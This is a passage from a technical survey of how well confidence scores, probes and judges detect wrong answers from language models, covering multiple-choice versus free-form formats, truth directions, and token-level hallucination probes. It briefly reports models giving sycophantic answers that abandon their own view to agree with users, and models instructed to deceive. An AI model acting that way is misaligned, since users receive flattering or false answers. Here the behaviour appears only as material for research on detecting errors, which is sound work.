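An adjustment that corrects the probabilities after one prompt doesn't correct them after another. Kim and Kang measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. After the bare question, token scores adjusted for that prompt had a Brier score of 0.196. Using the adjustment fitted after the full request raised the score by 0.124. Both prompts were free-form and the answers were identical, so a validation has to match more than the question's format.

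### Questions with several right answers

Grouping replies by meaning handles paraphrases, but an open question can also have several different correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 replies, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. A detector based on agreement gives acetaminophen a confidence of only 0.3, although it is a correct answer and 90% of the replies are correct. Ordinary multiple-choice questions have one right option each, so validating a detector on them would never reveal this failure.

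To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as asking for one person who won a given prize between two dates. Widening the dates adds correct answers without otherwise changing the question. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
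| Confidence from agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |

Accuracy rose while all these confidence scores fell. Agreement fell most, by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates between them. Mixing questions with different numbers of answers reduced the AUROC of agreement from 0.802 to 0.753. P(True) scores one answer at a time, so the number of alternatives affected it less, but it was still a worse detector than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.729 on single-answer questions and 0.667 on the mixture.

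Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. This could miss errors when a model alternates confidently between a right answer and a wrong one, because the sum would be high for both. In their tests, it did not worsen detection on single-answer questions (AUROC 0.805) and slightly outperformed agreement on the mixture (0.767).

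### Tests of recent commercial models

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so tests of them mostly rely on stated confidence or agreement. The semantic-sampling study compared the two on five commercial models from the first half of 2026. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without options, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
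| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Across three benchmarks, agreement was better calibrated in 12 of 15 cases. Claude was one of the exceptions because it often repeated the same wrong answer. Its average agreement on SimpleQA was about 84%, far above its accuracy. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, so a false answer that it gives every time gets full confidence.

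Other tests of stated confidence still use multiple-choice questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 private four-option questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

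Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took both tests, and Claude's stated confidence was better calibrated in both formats. But Claude was underconfident on all four types of multiple-choice question and mostly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that it answered without options. Its accuracy on that exam was 21%, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.46. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of that error, so most of it must come from overconfidence.

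Difficulty may explain this better than format. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models estimated a person's age at death and how likely that estimate was to be within a set number of years of the truth. For the narrowest range, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. If removing the answer options makes questions harder, some overconfidence should appear even if models judge their own answers the same way.

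The two tests also treated missing confidence ratings in opposite ways. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted an unusable reply as a random guess at 25% confidence, while the semantic-sampling study counted a missing percentage as 100%. The 25% figure is the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and open questions have no equivalent baseline.

### Which scores still exist without options

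| Score | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter probability | The chosen letter's share of the listed options | Undefined |
| String probability | Usually just the probability of one letter | Defined, but sensitive to phrasing, length and prompt |
| Stated confidence | Defined, with chance level as a natural floor | Defined, with no such floor |
| P(True) | Defined | Defined, using the same true/false question |
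| Agreement | Share of replies with the same letter | Share of replies with the same meaning |
| P(IK) | Chance of choosing correctly, including lucky guesses | Chance of producing a correct answer |

The letter probability is the only one of these scores that can't be used on free-form text, and it is also the best calibrated on multiple choice. If a detector gets worse when a string probability replaces it, the cause could be either the missing options or the change of score. Measuring agreement or P(True) on the same questions in both formats avoids this ambiguity because the score stays the same.

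## Detectors trained on one format and tested on another

Probes and fine-tuned judges apply whatever they learned from their training answers to new ones. The direct test across formats is to train them on one format, freeze their weights and score answers in the other. Kapoor and colleagues did this in 2024 with the small open models of the time.

### Crossing the formats on the same exam

One study used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual four-option form and without the options. In the open form, a model had to write an answer equivalent to the correct option, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded it. On five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from a human estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average, so the open answers had noisier labels than the lettered ones.

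Kapoor and colleagues first compared scores that need no training. They used the probability of the chosen option for multiple choice, and perplexity, the reciprocal of the length-normalised score, for open answers. The option probability separated right answers from wrong ones well, and did so better in more capable models. Perplexity was mostly uninformative and didn't improve with capability. From the multiple-choice results alone, one would have expected error detection to improve as models became more capable.

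They then trained three detectors, each of which estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct:

- The probe is a small neural network that reads the last layer's activations and leaves the language model unchanged.
- The second detector adds low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices inside the language model, so that training can change the activations as well.
- The third also uses adapters, but it puts the question of correctness to the model in a prompt and reads the probabilities of two tokens that stand for "no" and "yes".

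Across six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, detectors transferred less well from multiple choice to open answers than in the reverse direction. The frozen probe transferred poorly from multiple choice to open answers. The prompted adapters did almost as well when trained on the other format as when trained on the target format, and adapters trained on multiple choice beat a probe trained on open answers. The choice of detector therefore mattered more than the format of the training data.

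Kapoor and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. Lucky guesses alone should not produce it, because they should do equal harm in both directions. The model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses among four options on the rest gets about 30 of its 40 guesses wrong, so a detector trained on these answers should learn to give each guess a 75% chance of being wrong. Without the options, all 40 are wrong, and those probabilities are 25 points too low. A detector trained on the open answers gives guesses a 100% chance of being wrong when the true figure on multiple choice is 75%. The ECE is 0.10 either way (0.4 × 0.25), and the guesses still rank as more likely to be wrong than the known answers.

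The list of options is a more likely cause. A detector trained on multiple choice can compare the chosen option with the rejected ones, but it can't do this on free-form text. A detector trained on open answers uses only the question and the answer, which multiple-choice tests also include.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the prompted adapters on the models' solutions to 62 easy programming problems. The adapters' training data did not include computer programs. The untrained baseline is a version of P(True).

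| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 of 62 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 of 62 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Training improved ranking for all three models but made calibration slightly worse for two of them. The Llama figures are weak evidence about ranking because the AUROC compares incorrect programs with only two correct ones.

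### Narrower changes of format in newer models

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) changes only where the probe reads the activations. It trained the probes on trivia answers followed by an extra token for a true/false evaluation, then applied them, without retraining, at the end of the answer with no such token. On Gemma-2 2B, a small neural-network probe still worked well and clearly beat the linear ones. On Llama-3.2 3B, transfer was near chance, and on Qwen-2.5 3B, no probe gave a significant result.

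Both tests used trivia questions, so a change of subject can't explain these failures. A monitor can get around the problem by appending the same true/false evaluation to any free-form answer and reading the activations there. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) uses the same approach. It adds a small amount of computation for every answer.

Kapoor's asymmetry doesn't hold everywhere. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes transferred better from fixed answers to free-form ones than the other way around. The paper trained probes on MNLI, where a model picks one of three labels for a pair of sentences, and on TriviaQA, where it writes a short answer. The MNLI probe reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA probe reached only 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI.

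However, these probes predicted the model's verification of its answer, which can differ from whether the answer is correct. The two datasets also involve different tasks, so the result doesn't directly contradict Kapoor and colleagues. But it makes it unwise to assume that transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice answers is generally easier than the reverse.

*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) sets up a test closer to deployment. It trains probes on question answering, verification and multiple choice, then uses them to score open-ended text, including claims in biographies. It compares them with probes trained on just 256 labelled claims from biographies. This is the right comparison because someone who can label a few hundred free-form claims may not need transfer. The labels for the training tasks and the open-ended text also come from different sources, so any loss in performance would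 combine the effects of format and grading.

### What a probe can learn instead of correctness

A probe learns whatever in the activations predicts its labels, which can include the subject of the question. If a model often gets law questions wrong but rarely misses geography questions, the probe can do quite well by recognising law questions, without assessing the answers.

Kapoor and colleagues tested how well a detector could predict correctness from the question alone. They kept the correctness labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options, so the answers no longer helped predict the labels. A prompted-adapter detector trained on this data did about as well as the ordinary frozen probe, though much worse than the same detector trained on the real answers. Embeddings from separate, general-purpose text models also did about as well as the probe. Much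 of the probe's success could therefore have come from differences in question difficulty.

This shortcut also inflates scores on cross-format tests. The MMLU questions cover the same subjects with and without the options, so a detector that has learned only which subjects are hard would transfer well between the two formats. It would then fail on a user's questions if their difficulty followed a different pattern. Kapoor and colleagues' prompted adapters must have learned more than this, because their performance dropped so much when the answers were wrong, but a plain probe might not have.

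The letter of the answer could be another shortcut. Lee and Son found that uncertain models tend to pick options near the top of a long list. Suppose the model that knows 60 answers out of 100 always picks A when it doesn't know. Its known answers are spread evenly over four letters, and 10 of its 40 guesses happen to be right:

| Answer given | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 30 |
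| B, C or D | 45 | 0 |

A detector that flags every A catches all 30 errors. It scores each wrong answer above 45 of the 70 right ones and the same as the other 25, so its AUROC is (45 + 12.5) / 70, or 0.82. Without the options, the detector is useless because there is no letter to read. Shuffling the options wouldn't remove this shortcut, because the model would still choose A whenever it guessed. A tester could check for it by measuring AUROC separately for each answer letter.

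In a true/false test, a probe can also learn to predict the model's own answer. Suppose a model judges 95% of statements correctly. A probe trained to predict whether each statement is true could reach 95% accuracy by predicting the model's answer, but it would detect none of the model's errors because it would agree with every wrong answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) cite related evidence from Long and colleagues, who found that when a model is instructed to deceive, probes follow its instructed output rather than the truth.

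### Truth directions across tasks

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true text lies further along it than false text. The simplest version, the mean-difference probe, uses

direction = average activations for true text − average activations for false text

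If a model had one truth direction for all text, a probe that found it on exam questions would also work on free-form answers. Tests of this idea have given conflicting results.

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets covering short answers, summaries and sentence completion. The classes were balanced, so random guessing would score 50%.

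| Detector | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average accuracy elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic-regression probe | 82.3% | 54.4% |
| Mean-difference probe | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Asking the model, without training | 63.0% | 63.3% |

The trained detectors easily outperformed a simple prompt on TruthfulQA but did worse than the prompt everywhere else. Many of TruthfulQA's answers can be guessed from the wording of the options, so a probe with 82% accuracy may have learned little beyond those clues.

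*The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026) reports the same failure on other models. Probes trained on TruthfulQA got AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On HaluEval, a set of invented and genuine answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, which means they tended to rate the false answers as more truthful. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain a signal that separated the answers, but the TruthfulQA probes had not found it.

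Liu and colleagues got much better transfer by widening the training data to 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, none of which appeared in the test. Average accuracy on the same eight datasets rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the mean-difference probe. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each. Accuracy improved even more with variety when the whole model was fine-tuned, reaching 78%. Logistic regression reached 79%, but only when its training data included examples from the test datasets.

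The wrong answers in this collection came from option lists, altered facts and other language models, not from the tested model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

Training on plain statements gave more encouraging results. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple true and false statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on MMLU, short trivia answers, yes/no reading questions and one-sentence news summaries. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. Listing the possible answers to the yes/no questions generally helped, but the probes also worked without the list.

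Most of these tests also used supplied answers, but the trivia test used the model's own, 55.3% of which were right. At a fixed cutoff of 50%, the best-calibrated probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers as true, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. It had learned something that applied to free-form answers, but at this cutoff it accepted almost two-thirds of the errors.

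Bao and colleagues also found that transfer depends on the model. They trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low bar. Liu and colleagues' main experiments used a model from the weaker group, which may explain some of their trouble.

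Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using three newer models, one of them from the same Llama 3.1 family. They trained probes on the models' own answers to seven sets of questions covering trivia, biology, reading and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six sets also did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complex detector with 16 small networks did no better.

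None of these seven sets used lettered options, so, as with Mishra and colleagues' medical probes, removing options can't have caused the failures.

*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) measures this effect in Gemma-3, using probes that predict an error before the model writes its answer. Switching to another dataset of the same general type lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.709 for questions about a passage and from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions. The passage probes lost about a fifth of their advantage over guessing, and the medical probes lost more than half. When a cross-format test also switches datasets, a loss of about this size should be expected from the dataset change alone.

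The loss also differs between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model beat the majority guess by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 points on others. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost their whole advantage on other datasets. But in the test that moved the reading position, the Gemma probe held up and the Llama probe didn't. So a detector that still works on a given model after one kind of change may fail after another.

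### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from different standards for success. If a probe scores 0.70 on a new task where a purpose-built probe scores 0.90, Bao and colleagues would call that a success and Azizian and colleagues would call it a failure. Liu and colleagues' 69% can support either view, since it is far above guessing but ten points below what training on the target datasets achieves.

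Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general truth directions and ones specific to a type of text. They wrote statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic or within a work of fiction, and added descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. They then removed from the activations the directions that worked on all five types, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were still accurate on their own type of text, but near chance on the rest.

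A small calculation shows how such a mixture could produce all of these results. Suppose one general feature of the activations is on average 1 unit higher for right answers than for wrong ones in every task. Each task also has a feature of its own, which is 3 units higher for right answers in that task and is unrelated to correctness in the others. All features vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A mean-difference probe trained on one task gives the general feature a weight of 1 and the task's own feature a weight of 3. If d is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, then

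AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the training task, d is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) / √10, or 3.16. On a new task the specific feature adds only noise, so d falls to 1 / √10, or 0.32.

| Training data | AUROC on a training task | AUROC on a new task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Ten tasks | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Forty tasks | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| General feature alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |

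The probe trained on one task looks almost perfect on that task but transfers badly to others, like the TruthfulQA probes. Training on more tasks makes the probe rely less on task-specific features and improves transfer, as Liu and colleagues found, while adding examples of the same task would change nothing. If a feature specific to the training task is slightly lower (by 1 unit) for right answers on the new task, the AUROC drops to 0.33, which is one way a probe can score below chance, as on HaluEval.

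Two probes trained on different tasks in this example also point in almost unrelated directions, although both contain the same general feature. Their cosine similarity is only 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). So a shared direction could still exist even though Azizian and colleagues found that most of their probes had a similarity below 0.5. Their stronger evidence against one is that no combination of the other tasks' directions could match a probe trained on the target task.

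Cosine similarity can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose there are only two activations, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes with weights (1, 3) and (3, −1). The probes are exactly perpendicular, but the first activation varies so much that it dominates both scores, which correlate at 0.95. Ying and colleagues allow for this with a measure they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

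similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But nobody can use it to predict transfer to a new format in advance, because b comes from a probe trained on the target data.

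Ying and colleagues' probes failed on sycophantic answers, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, scoring about 0.55. The probes were trained on plain statements, but the sycophantic answers were to lettered MMLU questions, so the format changed along with the kind of dishonesty. The change of format can't fully explain the failure, because probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on sycophancy for the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 for the chat version, and both versions faced the same change.

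A single probe trained on every type of text at once, including sycophancy, worked well on all of them. *The Confidence Manifold* likewise found that joint training raised AUROC by 23 to 42 points on two question sets for three of its models. A general direction can therefore exist even when no single dataset is enough to find it. The general signal may also span more than one direction. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, transfer from trivia to questions about obscure subjects survived when the researchers kept 256 of Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions, but disappeared when they kept 16 or fewer.

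Changing the format also moves a model's activations. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical items and varied the wording, format, context and language. For each kind of change, a single transformation, made up of a shift, a rotation and a rescaling, accounted for 93 to 96% of the movement in the activations, so most of the movement was common to all the items.

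They didn't test detectors, but the three parts of the transformation would affect a linear probe differently. A shift adds the same amount to every score, and a rescaling multiplies the weighted sum by the same positive number. Both preserve the ranking but can make the threshold wrong. A rotation can also change the ranking, because the probe's weights then line up with different features. If most of the movement is shared, it might be possible to undo it using the same questions in both formats, without correctness labels. That would not help with errors that appear only when the answer options are removed.

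### Detection with and without a competing answer

Some detectors need a second answer to compare with the model's own, and multiple choice always supplies one. Tong, Bai and colleagues built such a detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) to catch cases where a model has learned the right answer but a misleading phrase in the question draws it to a wrong one. In their example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, but excludes anyone associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still picks Clapton, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

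The detector starts from the margin between the two answers:

margin = average log-probability per token of the model's answer − the same for the alternative

The method neutralises short pieces of the question one at a time, measures how much each changes the margin, deletes the most influential piece, then repeats. Deleting the misleading phrase behind a wrong answer should shift the model's preference towards the right answer, while deleting the decisive phrase behind a right answer should mostly leave the model unsure. A classifier combines these changes with features of the activations.

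The source of the alternative varied between the tests. On TriviaQA the model chose between the reference answer and a prepared wrong one. On DROP, which asks questions about a passage, and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the model wrote its own answer and a language model then made up an alternative. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | TriviaQA, choice of two | DROP, own answer | GSM8K, own answer |
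| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation, using an alternative | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.747 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on activations | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.719 |
| SelfCheckGPT, agreement among replies | 0.747 | 0.765 | 0.790 |

The method can therefore work on free-form answers if something supplies a plausible rival answer. The weaker result on GSM8K probably has more to do with the task, since an arithmetic mistake can arise at any step and needn't come from one misleading phrase. The probe also did worse on GSM8K than on the other two sets.

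The two-answer format gives the detector an advantage that a monitor wouldn't have, because the alternative is correct whenever the model is wrong. If a monitor has to invent an alternative, that answer may also be wrong, and deleting a misleading phrase might not shift the model's preference towards it. The detector transferred well to new subjects, scoring 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings after training on questions about scientists, but all of these questions still offered two candidate answers.

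Tong and colleagues also made a version for open questions that needs no alternative answer. It replaces the margin between two answers with the length-normalised probability of the model's own answer, which depends on phrasing as well as on belief. A deletion that makes both answers less probable by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged, but in the open-question version it looks like a loss of support for the model's answer.

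## From short answers to long replies

An error detector that works on a short answer, such as "George Washington", may still fail on an essay about him. A short answer gives the detector only one answer to judge, even without multiple-choice options, but a long reply can contain dozens of claims, and most of them may be true.

### Why one label per reply isn't enough

Suppose a reply makes 30 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 79% of such replies contain an error (1 − 0.95³⁰), so a detector that flagged every reply would usually be right, but the reader would still have to find the one or two wrong claims among the 30.

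Errors can also take up very little of the text. RAGTruth is a collection of 17,790 replies that models wrote from supplied material, with labels for hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported text). *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 hallucinated passages in it, with a median length of five tokens and a mean of 9.4. They therefore make up about 5% of the collection's 2.3 million tokens. The share can be much higher for weaker models. In the test data for *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 29% of the tokens from one small model and 59% of those from another were hallucinated.

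A detector for long replies has to locate errors, so its designers must choose a unit to score. Sentences are easy to separate, but *FactSelfCheck* (2025) points out that whether a sentence is true can depend on the sentences before it. "She won it twice" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is and what she won. Another approach is to have a second model rewrite the reply as short standalone claims and check each one. But the rewritten claims don't show which words in the reply were wrong, and the check has to wait until the sentence is finished. Entities, such as names, dates and citations, have clear boundaries, and a detector can score them as the model writes them.

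Detectors that rank text equally well can also differ in how accurately they mark the wrong passages. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, compares probes with fine-tuned judge models on short English texts. The best probe and the best judge had almost the same AUROC (0.760 and 0.758), but the passages the judge marked overlapped with the annotators' at 0.69 (1 is an exact match), while no probe exceeded 0.61.

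### Labelling entities by web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) assessed long replies entity by entity. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual replies, and wrote about ten times as many new prompts on specialist topics, famous people, research literature and American court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each reply and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels counted as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could count as an error if the search failed to confirm it.

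A person who checked 50 of the entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from just over 70% to just over 90%. For a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Real replies may be harder to check than text based on Wikipedia.

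Claude correctly labelled every passage it picked out that contained a planted error. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out. The tests score only the entities that Claude picked out, so a detector isn't penalised for missing an error that Claude also overlooked.

False positives in Claude's labels lower even a perfect detector's AUROC. Suppose 20 of 100 entities are wrong, and Claude labels those 20 as errors, along with about 13 of the 80 correct ones. A perfect detector gives those 13 the same low score as the other 67 correct entities, so its AUROC is (20 + 13/2) / 33, or 0.80. If half of the entities were wrong and Claude's false positive rate stayed the same, the AUROC would be 0.93.

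The best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.90. This may be because real replies contain many errors, or because the labels are cleaner than in the first example. Another possible explanation is that the probes partly learned to predict Claude's labelling mistakes, perhaps by flagging details that are hard to confirm online. Relabelling 224 replies with the larger Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

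### A score for every token

The probe computes a probability of hallucination at each token:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the model's activation at token i, w and b are the probe's fitted weights and offset, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In the phrase "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong. If its four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9, but averaging them would give only 0.33 and hide the error.

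In training, the probe first learns to match the label at every token. The emphasis then shifts to the highest score in each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a wrong date, while every token in a correct date must score low.

A stronger version adds low-rank adapters to the model, which can change what the model writes. In one configuration, adapters reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for changing the model's output prevented this loss and left the AUROC almost the same (0.890 with the penalty, 0.894 without it).

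### Comparison with semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, a relative of the agreement score that measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. For long replies, they cut the text just before each entity and had the model continue it ten times. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, with probes trained on a mixture of long and short text:

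| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact, long replies | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical replies | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy may do worse on long text because a sentence can continue correctly in several ways. After "She was born in", one continuation might give a year and another a town, and the method would count this as disagreement.

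The best detector on short answers can also be the wrong choice for long ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored higher than the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92) but lower on LongFact (0.74 against 0.85). *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports a worse result for long replies, finding that output probability and entropy alone don't reliably beat guessing.

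Asking the model about its own sentences also worked much worse on long text. The AUROC was 0.81–0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.58–0.68 on long replies, and fine-tuning the model for this task hardly helped.

Short answers are easier for detectors than long replies, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests. Obeso and colleagues had each model answer every trivia question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest for a detector, from the short answers but not from the long replies.

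HealthBench was not in the training data, so the lack of any drop in performance there is encouraging. But the training prompts included medical topics, so HealthBench tested new prompts more than a new subject.

The transfer to mathematics is more surprising, because the probes' training labels concerned names, dates and other factual details. The solutions contain no such entities, so each was scored by its highest token score and labeled by whether its final answer was correct. The AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the probe located the mistake. Longer solutions also have more chances to get a high score, so if harder problems need longer solutions, the score could predict errors partly through length.

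At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct entities, the probe with adapters caught 95% of the errors on TriviaQA but 72% on LongFact. In a test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped Llama-3.3-70B and made it decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. Out of 100 questions, the model's wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but its right answers also fell from 21 to 10.

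Some errors involve no false entity. In the claim that someone was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, but the person may never have been elected. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes had some training on them, but Obeso and colleagues still list these errors as a main limitation.

### Training on one length and testing on the other

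Short answers are much easier to label than long replies, so it would help if probes trained on short answers also worked on long replies. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some probes only on short TriviaQA answers and others only on long LongFact replies, varied the amount of training data, and ran each setting three times.

When tested on short answers, probes trained on long replies scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers. On long replies, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long replies. Training on more short answers improved their scores, but the gap remained at every training set size. Kapoor and colleagues found an asymmetry in the same direction between multiple-choice and open answers.

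A gap of 0.10 is large here. The main linear probe for this model scored 0.85 on LongFact, and 0.10 less would be 0.75, just below the 0.76 scored by perplexity, which needs no labels. A probe trained on thousands of short answers might therefore be no better than perplexity for monitoring long replies.

Labelling long replies may also take less work than it seems. For three other models, 2,000 labelled long replies per model were enough for a probe with adapters to score between 0.87 and 0.89 on LongFact. Replies labelled for one model can also be used to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's replies as on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other.

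### Predicting errors before the model answers

A probe can also read the activations for the question before the model writes anything, as *FacLens* (2025) does. A system could then search for the answer or decline to give one, instead of writing a bad reply. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) tested this kind of probe on five small open models.

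Their probe takes a weighted average of the activations across the prompt, with learned weights for the tokens. Like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), it is trained on repeated answers to each question (ten here), with the share of wrong answers as the target instead of a single right-or-wrong label.

These are the average AUROCs across the five models for probes trained this way:

| Questions | Before the answer | After the answer |
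| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD, answered with a phrase from a passage | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions, with a supporting passage | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA, combining several facts | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that prediction works best when answers are short and constrained, and that reading the answer becomes more useful as answers get longer. The table fits the first claim better than the second. HotpotQA also asks for short answers, so its larger gap probably comes from the extra reasoning.

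In additional tests, the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on yes/no questions before the answer. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, the same kind of probe scored 0.74 for one model and 0.50, which is chance, for another. The probes also did poorly on the longer replies in RAGTruth, scoring between 0.56 and 0.67 before the reply and between 0.56 and 0.65 after it, so testing after the reply gave no clear advantage.

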